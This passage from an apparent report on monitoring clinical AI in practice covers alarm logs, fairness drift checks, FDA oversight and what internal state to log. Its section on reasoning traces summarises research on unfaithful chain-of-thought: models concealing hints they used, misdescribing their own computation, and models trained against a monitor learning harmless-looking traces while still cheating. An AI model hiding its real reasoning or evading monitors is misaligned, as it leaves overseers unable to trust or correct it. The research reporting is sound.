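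Clinicians soon complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The log showed that 16.5 percent of all alarms fell in the first hour after admission. That hour made up only about 1 percent of monitoring time, so alarms were roughly fifteen times as frequent as they would have been if spread evenly. First-hour alarms also did little to predict deterioration, since patients who later suffered circulatory or respiratory failure set them off at about the same rate as patients who stayed stable. Because doctors are at the bedside during admission anyway, the team stopped sending them first-hour alerts. The clinicians had noticed the problem without the log, but the team used the log to measure it and had reason to think from the data that doctors would miss little useful warning.

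The second problem, which nobody at the bedside had noticed, was that BEACON predicted a lower risk of circulatory failure when a patient's last lactate test was older. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and BEACON uses it to make its predictions. Noori and colleagues examined records from the eight hours before a real circulatory failure. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have taken a falling score as a sign of improvement when it fell only because no new test had been done.

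The likely reason is that doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. In the training data, a recent test was therefore a sign of danger whatever its result, and a long gap was a sign that staff were not worried. Leo Anthony Celi, an intensive care doctor and researcher at MIT, complains more generally in *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Borfitz, 2026) that models learn how staff collect data, and from whom, instead of the disease itself.

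BEACON's developers had foreseen this. In the offline evaluation, Hyland and colleagues resampled the test data as though staff had measured every patient at regular intervals, and found only a minor effect. But the evaluation didn't cover every moment of a patient's stay. They defined circulatory failure as a lactate level above 2 millimoles per litre together with either low blood pressure or the use of drugs to raise it. When the lactate or blood pressure reading was missing, they could not tell whether the patient was in failure, so they labelled the moment "ambiguous" and left it out of both training and testing. This was a defensible way to keep doubtful labels out of the test, but it also removed the long gaps between blood tests, when the model failed. The live system had to score every patient every five minutes, including during those gaps.

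The drop from 0.18 to 0.01 probably doesn't track the same patients over time. Staff were watching the patients with fresh tests and thought those with day-old tests were safe, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison may also understate the danger. If confirming a failure requires a lactate result, failures in patients who weren't retested would not be counted.

BEACON may also have changed how often doctors ordered tests. In the four hours after a new alarm, the chance of a lactate test was 74 percent, compared with 60 percent in comparable periods without an alarm. After adjusting for the time since the last test, the researchers estimated a hazard ratio of 1.84 (95 percent confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62), which means that at any given moment an untested patient was 1.84 times as likely to get a test if an alarm had just sounded. The alarms may have prompted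 doctors to order the tests, but Noori and colleagues point out that the doctor and the software may instead have detected the same deterioration independently, and the log can't separate the two explanations.

If the alarms do prompt tests, they could make the problem of old data worse for patients with low scores. An alarm would lead to a fresh test, which keeps the score responsive, but patients with low scores would get no new test, and their scores would sink further as their last results aged.

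### A warning about women patients

The team used the same log to compare BEACON's accuracy between groups. For circulatory failure, the AUROC was 0.81 in women and 0.87 in men. For respiratory failure, the gap between the sexes was smaller, with 0.87 in women and 0.89 in men, but the AUROC fell from 0.97 in patients under 50 to 0.82 in those aged 65 or over.

To see whether the gap between the sexes was changing, the researchers used a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, a method that dates from 1954. Looking at each period separately can miss a small shift that persists, because no single period looks alarming. CUSUM adds up the excesses. In Bern it worked like this:

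1. Divide the pilot into 18-day windows. In each one, calculate the AUROC for women and for men, and subtract the smaller from the larger. Call the result the gap, *d*.
2. Use the first two windows to estimate the normal gap, *μ*, and its standard deviation, *σ*, which measures how much it usually varies.
3. In each window, subtract from *d* the normal gap and an allowance of half a standard deviation, so that ordinary wobble does not accumulate.
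4. Add what is left to a running total, *S*. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Give a warning if the total passes four standard deviations.

As a formula:

*S*(now) = max(0, *S*(before) + *d* − *μ* − 0.5*σ*)

The warning level in Bern was 0.225, so *σ* was about 0.056 and the allowance about 0.028. In early February 2026 the gap for circulatory failure jumped to 0.311 and the total reached 0.231, just over the warning level. If the total was zero before that, the normal gap must have been about 0.052, because 0.311 − 0.052 − 0.028 = 0.231. The total would have doubled to 0.462 if the gap had stayed at 0.311 for another window, but it declined instead.

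Noori and colleagues think the spike reflected small numbers of patients, and a simple calculation supports this. The pilot included 64 women over 114 days, or about ten per window. If five of the ten went into circulatory failure and each woman is counted once, there are 25 ways to pair a woman who deteriorated with one who did not, and the AUROC is the share of these pairs that the model ranks correctly. If the model ranks one woman who deteriorated below all five who did not, it gets five pairs wrong and the AUROC drops by 0.20. One or two unusual patients could therefore have produced most of the gap.

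Two features of the method made a false warning more likely. The team estimated normal variation from only two windows, and similar values in those windows would have set the warning level very low. The gap is also always the larger figure minus the smaller, so chance differences in either direction increase it. For the same reason, a gap of 0.311 does not by itself show that the model did worse for women in that window.

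The method can be slow as well as oversensitive. With these settings, a gap that rose from 0.052 to 0.10 and stayed there would add only 0.02 per window, so the warning would come after twelve windows, or about seven months. A unit with ten women per window therefore gets false warnings caused by single patients and has to wait months for warnings about real changes. Including more patients, either through longer windows or by combining several hospitals, would remedy both problems.

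A *permutation test* is another way to check whether a gap could be due to chance. The analyst shuffles the labels "woman" and "man" among the patients many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the real one. Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, on 1,000 invented patients with a gender difference deliberately built into the data. They measured how much more often a model correctly flagged one sex than the other. The difference was 0.256 for a simple logistic regression, which chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.008), and 0.055 for a random forest, which chance would often produce (p = 0.57). Because both models learned from the same biased data, the second result calls for care. A gap that could be due to chance may still be real, and this also applies to Bern's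 overall difference between 0.81 and 0.87.

### Tetanus in Ho Chi Minh City

The Vietnamese pilot followed 15 patients, 14 of them men, at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases. Each wore a sensor that measured the pulse with light, and the model analysed the waveform for signs of the most severe stage of tetanus.

Alerts became more frequent as patients got worse, as the designers intended, but they stayed frequent while patients recovered. A plausible explanation is that the training data included few examples of recovery. More than 70 percent of the patients in the data came from studies that recorded waveforms only up to about the fifth day in hospital, when tetanus is near its peak. Recovery takes weeks, and drugs and rehabilitation change the pulse during that time.

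At night, 39.8 percent of alerts had a predicted probability of at least 90 percent, compared with 14.6 percent by day. Noori and colleagues suggest that nursing and treatment disturb the signal in the daytime. However, the share of such alerts was lower at weekends (13.2 percent) than on weekdays (21.4 percent), whereas it would be expected to be higher if quiet were the whole explanation. The study had only 15 patients, so the pattern may depend on who happened to be in the unit.

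A clinician's opinion of an alert and the later outcome belong in separate fields, as one patient's records show. As this patient's tetanus became severe, a doctor immediately confirmed eight alerts and dismissed or was unsure of five others. The patient reached the severe stage within six hours of each of those five. A hospital that scored the model by the doctor's immediate feedback would have counted them against it. Another 24 alerts for the same patient came more than six hours away from the change, and the researchers classed them as false.

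### Consistency in San Diego

US hospitals must report how well they treat severe sepsis, using a 63-step procedure that staff normally carry out by reading patients' notes. In San Diego, an automated system did this work, with the language model answering up to 17 questions about each patient. The model was needed for 48 of the 60 patients.

The mean agreement of 95.4 percent between repeated answers measures consistency. It does not directly measure accuracy, because a model that gave the same wrong answer seven times would score 100 percent. Agreement is more useful for finding questions that the model answers inconsistently. Its answers agreed 98.9 percent of the time on where a patient went after discharge, which notes usually state outright. Agreement fell to 90.0 percent on whether a particular note showed that the patient had already left, and the answers conflicted at least once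 for 36.6 percent of the patients concerned. A trip to another ward for a scan can look much like a departure. Someone checking the reports by hand could start with the question about whether the patient had left.

The researchers saw no sign that the data changed from month to month, though they were unlikely to detect a slow change in an 89-day pilot.

### Missed appointments in New York

In a New York pilot, Mount Sinai Health System used an Epic model that predicts whether a patient will miss an appointment. Staff could respond by phoning the patient or double-booking the slot. Epic had developed the model on more than 7 million appointments from two health systems between 2014 and 2017. Between May and December 2025, its AUROC at Mount Sinai was 0.646.

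AUROC measures only ranking. A model could double all its probabilities and keep the same AUROC, but a clinic that double-booked based on those probabilities would have a crowded waiting room. The probabilities also need to match what happens, a property called *calibration*. The model overestimated missed appointments by between 5.4 and 13.0 percentage points in the morning, afternoon and night. It underestimated them in the evening, from 17:00 to 21:59, predicting that 31.7 percent of patients would miss their appointments when 58.5 percent did.

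Evening appointments made up 2,122 of the 2.9 million records, or 0.07 percent, so an error of 27 points there had almost no effect on the overall figures. Women's health accounted for 42.2 percent of evening appointments, compared with 5.9 percent at other times. The model's designers had probably seen too few clinics of this kind to fit them well.

The model also gave too much weight to booking changes. When staff had altered an appointment, the predicted risk of absence rose by 10.2 points, while actual absences rose by 3.8 points.

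Severe weather affected every type of clinic at once. During heat waves, thunderstorms, flash floods and winter storms, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.46 percentage points. The model's AUROC fell by up to 0.084, which would take it to about 0.56, close to guessing. Its 22 inputs described the appointment and the patient's history, but not the weather. The records had no weather field either, so the researchers used the date of each appointment to join the log to the US National Weather Service's archive.

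*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, use or accuracy, and it can begin outside the model. Noori and colleagues describe a case at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which used a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In March 2023, Clalit switched its laboratories to a new kit for measuring an enzyme called LDH. The results began to shift, although neither the patients nor the model had changed, and automatic monitoring of the model's inputs detected the shift by the middle of the year. The effect would have been small, since in an 18-month simulation predicted risk changed by more than one percentage point for about 1 percent of patients. The same change in a more important input could have affected which patients nurses called.

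### When a prediction changes the outcome

Hospital predictions are meant to prompt action, and successful action can make a correct prediction look wrong. Statisticians call this effect of predictions on outcomes *performativity*. It makes hospital predictions harder to check against what happened than weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather.

Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would collapse without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the collapses, so ten patients collapse. An analyst who compares alarms with outcomes will count only ten correct alarms instead of 40. More effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will learn that such patients are at low risk and may stop flagging them.

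The opposite error is also possible. If BEACON's alarms prompt lactate tests, some of those tests will find high lactate that nobody would otherwise have measured. Each confirmed failure then counts in the model's favour, partly because the alarm led to the test.

The care robot would have this problem even with perfect sensors. If a low score prompts the robot to ask the woman about her tablets and she then takes them, the box is empty by morning. Anyone who compares the low score with the empty box will record a false alarm, even though she took the tablets because the robot asked. The manager who lowered the threshold because clients complained of needless questions may have relied on a count of false alarms made this way.

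Recording what people did after each output lets an analyst separate treated patients from untreated ones, but the two groups differ from the start because doctors treat the patients who look sickest. In New York, patients whom staff phoned had a missed-appointment rate 4.3 percentage points lower than the rest. However, staff chose whom to phone, so the calls may not explain the difference.

A cleaner method is to withhold the prediction from the people who could act on it. BEACON's short silent run did this, and the Vietnamese pilot did so in effect by sending its alerts to a study doctor who was not treating the patients. However, such a test cannot show whether the alerts help, and it becomes hard to justify once people believe they do.

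Randomisation can answer both questions. The Bern pilot took place inside a trial in which two parts of the intensive care unit switch between periods with and without BEACON's alerts. The trial compares deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure. The MedLog pilot covered only patients in the periods with alerts, so it could not show whether the alarms caused the extra blood tests. Comparing blood tests between the two kinds of period across the whole trial could show this.

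Trials like this are rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 had links to a registered prospective trial, and three had evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

### The FDA and performance after launch

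The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing hospital. It asks which measures people use after launch, where their data come from, what prompts a closer look, how people respond when performance falls, and how users' habits affect performance. The document states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on December 1, 2025.

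The replies differed largely according to who would have to do the work. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the trade associations AdvaMed and MDMA argued that quality rules already oblige manufacturers to monitor their products, so AI needs no separate system. Hospitals wanted monitoring in proportion to risk, and their association also asked for adverse event reports that capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms, according to *24x7*. In its *Washington Download* (2025), the medical informatics association AMIA supported continuous monitoring, with hospitals pooling data and measuring patients' outcomes as well as accuracy.

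General duties exist, as the manufacturers say, but they did not lead anyone to find the sepsis model's weakness. A manufacturer also cannot see an old blood test or an evening clinic unless the hospital shares its records. The pilot results support the informatics association's position, at least on pooling, because Bern alone had too few women in its data to interpret its warning.

A significant change to a device normally requires a new application to the FDA. In December 2022, Congress authorised an alternative for changes that a manufacturer plans in advance, the *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA reviews the intended changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment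 of their benefits and risks.

If the robot's tablet detector were a regulated device, its manufacturer might have a plan to retrain it on new camera footage, as long as each version still recognises at least 95 of 100 untaken doses in a fixed test. Under the plan, the manufacturer could not release a version that recognised only 93, or lower the threshold unless the plan mentioned that change. The plan thus turns some future designed parameters into commitments that an inspector can check if the manufacturer has logged each change and its test results.

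Such a plan governs changes the manufacturer makes to the product. It would not have covered Clalit's new test kit or the Bern hospital's new data system, which changed the model's inputs but not the model itself. It would also not apply to New York's appointment model, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes scheduling and other administrative software from the definition of a medical device.

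In 2026 the FDA consulted again and commissioned some monitoring. In August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including their monitoring after launch. The paper's risk framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the idea. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

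On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026), a health care safety nonprofit, announced that the FDA had contracted it to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to a Chinese-language news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), participating hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data, ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory, and a public website will display the results. In November, ECRI's chief executive was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

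Twelve months would include a winter and a few software updates, and many hospitals together could provide the numbers that Bern lacked. But if the hospitals send only predictions and outcomes, without details of what staff did after each output, the website could rank a device poorly because doctors had acted on its warnings in time.

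## Internal state and the log that is sent

Comparing a system's outputs with what happened to patients can reveal a fault. Finding the cause usually requires some of the system's *internal state*, which is everything it holds while it works, including computed values, memory and reasoning text. Much of this disappears within seconds, and much of the rest never leaves the device or the vendor's server. The *transmitted log* is the part of the records that the device or server sends to someone else.

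### Two robots and one entry

Suppose two of the care agency's robots each send "dose taken" at 20:03. In one flat, the camera filmed a man putting a tablet in his mouth and swallowing. In the other, a woman keeps the camera switched off, and the software inferred that she had taken her dose when her tablet box was opened. The two entries are identical, so nobody at the agency can tell from them which dose was filmed and which was inferred.

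If 1 percent of camera-based entries and 10 percent of lid-based entries are false, and the agency receives equal numbers of each, then 5.5 percent of its "dose taken" entries are false. A nurse would have no better figure for either client, although the rate would be 1 percent for the man's camera and 10 percent for the woman's lid. A doctor considering raising her dose would need the 10 percent figure.

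Both robots had this information, but the message had no field for it. Adding "basis: camera" or "basis: lid" would take a few bytes and send no pictures. The field should describe what the sensor detected and leave the interpretation to the reader. Even video of someone appearing to swallow does not prove that they took the tablet, because they can hold it in their cheek and spit it out later.

### What drops out at each layer

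Suppose that the lid-based robot uses a language model, which reads the sensor results and decides what to enter. Information then drops out at eight layers, listed here roughly in order of distance from the computation:

| Layer | Example | What drops out | Who decides | Can anyone recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | The numbers computed from the prompt | Nearly everything except the chosen words | The model's developer | Yes, with the model and the full text |
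| Memory | "Usually takes her tablets at eight" | Earlier versions, when the software updates it | The manufacturer | Only from a snapshot |
| Reasoning trace | "Lid open 28 seconds at the usual time, so probably taken" | All of it, if the vendor withholds it | The model's vendor | Only if the vendor kept it |
| Intermediate decisions | Do not ask her; do not alert a nurse | Decisions that lead to no message | The manufacturer | Sometimes, by a rerun |
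| Final output | "Dose taken" | The word "probably" | The manufacturer | Only from the trace or a stored score |
| Local log | Lid times, software version, "dose taken" | Old entries, when storage fills | The manufacturer, or the agency's settings | Until the robot overwrites it |
| Transmitted log | "Dose taken, 20:03" | Anything without a field | The manufacturer and the agency | From the local log, while it lasts |
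| Explanation shown to a user | "Mum took her tablets at eight." | The source and the doubt | The app's designer | From the transmitted log, if it holds them |

*Activations* are the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Storing them all is impractical for a large language model. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces about 1.3 megabytes for every token (a word or part of a word), or 13 gigabytes for an exchange of 10,000 tokens. There is also little need to store them, because anyone who has the model and the complete text, including the reasoning, can run the text through again and compute practically the same numbers, even if the model picked its words at random. A hospital that rents a model from a vendor cannot do this itself, because it does not have the model and often lacks the complete text.

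Memory is easier to store but also easier to lose. If the software rewrites its notes on the client every night, the version that influenced a decision at 8 p.m. will be gone by the next morning.

The last layer can add material as well as drop it. If the daughter taps "Why?" in her app, a language model that has only the words "dose taken", and not the lid times or the reasoning, may write a fluent explanation that looks like an account of the decision but isn't based on it.

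### Is a reasoning trace evidence of the reason?

A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its answer. It reads like an explanation, and researchers often use it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers on such traces from 2024 and 2025. In 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, a central claim depended on the trace accurately describing the model's computation.

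Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it is such an account. Barez and colleagues set four conditions, which the robot's trace can illustrate:

1. Each step matters. If the software replaces "lid open" with "lid shut" in the trace and the model still concludes "dose taken", that step did no work.
2. The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning. It does not if the real cause was the note in memory about her usual habits.
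3. The trace mentions every critical factor, though not every calculation.
4. The steps are sound reasoning.

Investigators should drop the fourth condition because they need an accurate record of a bad inference. Barez and colleagues also accept that a model may reason badly.

Most tests of faithfulness change something and check whether the answer or explanation changes. Barez and colleagues review the early ones. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct choice was always in the same position. Accuracy on later questions fell by up to 36 percent, and the models' explanations never mentioned the position. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced activations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for sums of that size, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the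 one.

In another 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in about 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. Chua and Evans, using their own hints, measured 59 percent for the same DeepSeek model, so the rate evidently depends on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) likewise treats faithfulness as dependent on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a hospital cannot apply a figure from mathematics problems to discharge summaries.

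In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. This changed the answer only about 10 percent of the time.

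This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model may use a clue and still reach the answer without it. Afolabi and colleagues call their result a lower bound for this reason. Across all the questions, deletions lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points. They also report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares the share of wrong answers that improved with the share of right answers that were harmed, and ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers.

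The test with hints is more worrying. When the prompt ended with a false hint, such as "The correct answer is option B", the models chose the hinted answer 74 to 85 percent of the time, and accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. A model might reasonably defer to a user who states the answer outright, but doctors give each other similar hints when they write "probably anxiety" in a referral letter. If that remark influences a model's answer, the model may still justify anxiety from the symptoms alone. The input log would contain the remark, so the prompt is better evidence of this influence than the model's stated reasoning.

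The position effect seen in earlier models had almost disappeared in this study. When the examples always put the right answer at B, the models wrongly chose B in 1 or 2 percent of cases. Results from 2023 models are therefore a poor guide to current models, which may do better or worse.

On hard problems, though, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing out the steps, in which case the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept this and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. They also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that traces exposed models that were cheating on their training tasks. A monitor can detect cheating this way even if the trace leaves out a good deal.

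A trace gives an investigator good leads. If the robot's trace mentions the client's usual habits, the next step is to rerun the decision without that note in memory. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) similarly argues that a checklist can verify what a clinical model stated but not why, so testing faithfulness requires an intervention.

### When the vendor returns only a summary

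Many hospitals cannot get the trace. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting now returns the raw text, and recent models return no reasoning text unless the customer requests the summary. A different model writes that summary. OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning of its hosted models either, although it reports how many tokens the reasoning used. Anthropic mentions preventing misuse as a reason, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that its o3 and o4-mini models show only summaries "for safety".

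A software setting, chosen months before anything goes wrong, determines whether a hospital's log includes any of the AI system's reasoning. If the hospital keeps the default, the reasoning field will be empty.

A summary also adds a second place where a reason can go missing. Suppose the model's raw text included "the referring doctor suspects anxiety", and the summary omits it. An investigator with only the summary cannot tell whether the diagnosing model ignored the remark or the summarising model cut it. The log should therefore label the text as a summary by another model. If it is stored under "reasoning", readers may mistake it for the original.

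Asking the model to justify itself in its answer is no substitute, because the result is an explanation written for the reader. Afolabi and colleagues tested this kind of explanation. Anthropic also warns that several of its models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning.

Some experiments are also impossible without open weights. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a way to test medical models that read images. Researchers edit the reasoning and supply it either as evidence in the prompt or in the place where the model's own reasoning would go. The second method is the stronger test, because a model may simply defer to text in a prompt. It requires open weights because the researchers must control everything the model reads.

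A hospital can still keep the encrypted copy of the full reasoning that Anthropic returns, which the customer's software passes back to continue a conversation. Anthropic's servers can decrypt this copy, but the customer cannot. It is inexpensive to store, and after a serious incident the hospital could ask Anthropic to decrypt it, although the documentation describes no procedure for this. The hospital should also log the status of each response. OpenAI notes that a model can use up its token limit while still reasoning and return no visible answer. Without the status, that failure looks like a crash or a lost message.

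The alternative is to run an open model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how those who run the company's open-weight model can pass on its raw reasoning. Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, find that open models are easier to audit and control locally, while proprietary ones tend to be better at complex reasoning. A hospital would give up some quality for access to reasoning text that may not be faithful. That may be a fair trade for routine extraction from notes, but it is harder to justify for difficult diagnoses if access to the text is the only reason for it.

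### Right diagnosis, unsafe route

Intermediate decisions are better evidence than reasoning text in one respect. If a system recommends sending a patient home on day two, a doctor can judge that recommendation against what was known that day, without needing to know whether the system's reasoning text faithfully describes the computation that produced it.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, judged such decisions on a large scale. They replayed 300 past cases to AI systems: 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records, and 108 teaching cases from a public collection called ASCENT. Seven systems took the Chinese cases and four took the others. The replay worked like this:

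1. The researchers divided each case into checkpoints, 1,298 in all. At each one, a system received only the evidence available by then, plus its own earlier decisions.
2. The system named likely diagnoses and recommended tests, treatment and where the patient should go next.
3. Raters scored each decision for clinical validity, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). One bad element was enough to give the whole decision a bad score.
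4. At the end, they judged whether the final diagnosis was acceptable.

A language model scored every decision. People with clinical backgrounds, three per case, then scored a sample of 300 complete replays containing 1,372 decisions, and senior physicians settled the wide disagreements. The headline figures rest on these human scores. They cover only the replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis:

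| Source | Included a decision with moderate or severe potential harm | Included a clinically unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 24.3% |

The margins are wide. For the Chinese hospital, the 95 percent interval around 55.2 runs from 42.9 to 66.9.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6 percent of the Chinese hospital replays. A log of its final diagnoses would therefore list about 92 successes per 100 admissions, but it would not show that about 32 of those successes included a potentially harmful decision on the way. Such a log would also mislead a hospital choosing between products. Gemma-3-27B reached acceptable diagnoses more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a larger share of its successes included a potentially harmful decision.

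A log of every recommendation would still miss the most common failure, which was omission. In the Chinese cases, 42.0 percent of failures were time-critical actions that the system did not recommend, compared with 15.0 percent for settling on a diagnosis too early. An omitted drug leaves no entry, so a reviewer can find the omission only by comparing the recommendations with the evidence available at the time. The record therefore needs timestamped inputs as well as decisions.

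The percentages are less alarming than they look, partly because longer stays offer more chances to fail. If one decision in four is potentially unsafe and the decisions are independent, a stay with four decisions has a 68 percent chance of including at least one unsafe one. The percentages are higher in the sources with more checkpoints per case, which number 5.8 in MIMIC-IV, 4.8 in the Chinese hospital and 2.7 in ASCENT. The study did not score the original doctors' decisions the same way, so it is unknown whether they would have done better. The replay also returned no result for tests those doctors had not ordered, even when the system's request was sensible.

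The raters also disagreed about harm. In a pilot, ten of them scored the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model rated 50.0 percent of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5 percent under the human standard. A hospital that used software alone to review its intermediate decisions would get about twice as many warnings as clinicians thought justified.

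Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after someone catches an error. They took 150 first errors and continued each replay with different feedback. Telling the system only to reconsider resolved 24.8 percent of the errors, while explaining the problem and the right action resolved 73.6 percent. But within the next two checkpoints, a new and unrelated unsafe problem followed 30.2 percent of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7 percent of the instructions to reconsider. One possible reason is that the system kept applying the correction after new results had made it out of date. It would therefore be unwise to stop detailed logging once an error is recorded as corrected.

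### The case for keeping internal state

The argument from reconstruction has four premises:

1. Different internal states can produce the same output.
2. The right remedy depends on which state produced it.
3. The state disappears unless someone saves it.
4. The saved state identifies the cause.

The example of the two robots establishes the first two premises, since a faulty lid sensor and a faulty camera model need different repairs. The third premise is true of memory and sensor readings, but less so of activations that can be recomputed. The fourth depends on the type of state. A lid time, a score and a threshold enter directly into the decision, so they identify its cause fairly well, but a reasoning trace may not, for the reasons above. The argument therefore supports keeping readings, scores, settings and memory more strongly than keeping reasoning text.

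Recording internal state can also provide early warning, if trouble shows up inside the system before it affects the output and somebody is checking. Suppose the detector's threshold is 0.80 and its scores for one client fall from 0.95 to 0.82 over a month. The transmitted log still contains "dose taken" every evening, but an agency that sees the scores has time to clean the camera before they fall below the threshold. Reasoning text can serve the same purpose, even if it mentions problems only some of the time.

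A manufacturer that wants warnings from a model's traces should keep those warnings out of the model's training. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded models during training for traces that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces and continued to misbehave.

### The case against

A system's internal state reveals more about a person than its output does. The output "Dose taken" records one fact about an evening. The clip behind it shows the woman in her kitchen, the memory file describes a year of her habits, and the reasoning may contain unchecked guesses, such as that she seems confused or has been drinking. Once such a guess is logged, it can reach a relative or an insurer. This objection to logging internal state is strongest for pictures, memory and free text, and has little force for a score or the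 word "lid".

Another objection is that people trust an answer more when they can read the reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates, 25 in each group, judged whether an AI's answers to difficult science problems were right. Half were wrong. The paper concludes that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but in its figures, reading a trace raised acceptance of right answers and made little difference to acceptance of wrong ones. People who read a trace accepted 76 percent of the right answers and about 55 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 61 and 53 percent for people who saw only the answer.

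A one-sided explanation written afterwards did slightly worse, at 75 and 58 percent. Arguments both for and against the answer protected participants best, cutting acceptance of wrong answers to about 47 percent. None of the participants were clinicians, and Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not solve themselves. The closest real case is a patient or relative reading an explanation. A manufacturer could give the daughter reasons for doubt as well as for belief.

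Traces and memory files often repeat names and diagnoses from the prompt, so storing them creates a security risk by giving a thief a second copy to steal. Deleting them early and keeping them apart from the logs that staff use every day both help.

Cost is a strong reason not to log activations and continuous video, but not a strong reason to leave out text. OpenAI says the reasoning for one response can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. At four bytes per token, 20,000 tokens take up 80 kilobytes. The time needed to read them is a larger expense than storage.

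### Systems that send only an alert

Some home systems process sound or video on the device and send only a conclusion. A fall detector might analyse each second of sound from a bedroom, delete it, and send "possible fall, 02:14". Nobody at the company can listen to the bedroom, and someone who breaks into its servers finds no recordings. For many people this is the only acceptable way to have a microphone in the bedroom. A year of alerts and reminders still reveals when a person sleeps, eats and gets up at night.

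A missed fall leaves less evidence than a false alarm. After a false alarm, the agency has a log entry, and the person can usually explain that she dropped a pan. After a missed fall, there is no entry. The sound that could show why the detector failed was discarded within a second, and the transmitted log is the same as for a quiet night or a night when the device was unplugged. As in the Vietnamese tetanus pilot, the manufacturer can use such a log to count false alarms but not misses.

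The device could fill part of this gap without sending any audio by reporting once an hour that it was working, along with its software version and the highest fall score of that hour. If a woman lay on the floor from 02:14 and the highest score was 0.78 against a threshold of 0.80, the detector nearly caught the fall. A score of 0.05 might mean that the microphone had failed or that she fell in another room. These numbers would help narrow down the cause, but only the recording could confirm it.

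A *local buffer* goes further by keeping detailed data on the device for a short time, continually overwriting the oldest part, and preserving or releasing the data only after an incident. How much it helps depends on how long it keeps the data. In the case of the woman whose daughter found her on the floor, the robot made its false entry at 20:03 and the nurse counted the tablets at 09:40, more than thirteen and a half hours later. A one-hour buffer would have erased the clip before 21:30.

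Seventy-two hours would cover that night and most weekends. Continuous video for that long takes about 32 gigabytes at the rate used earlier. Over the same period, 40-second clips around each of two daily doses take only 30 megabytes and record far less of her life. The clips would show whether she raised a glass or a tablet, but not how she fell in the hall at midnight. An agency has to decide in advance which of those questions it wants to be able to answer.

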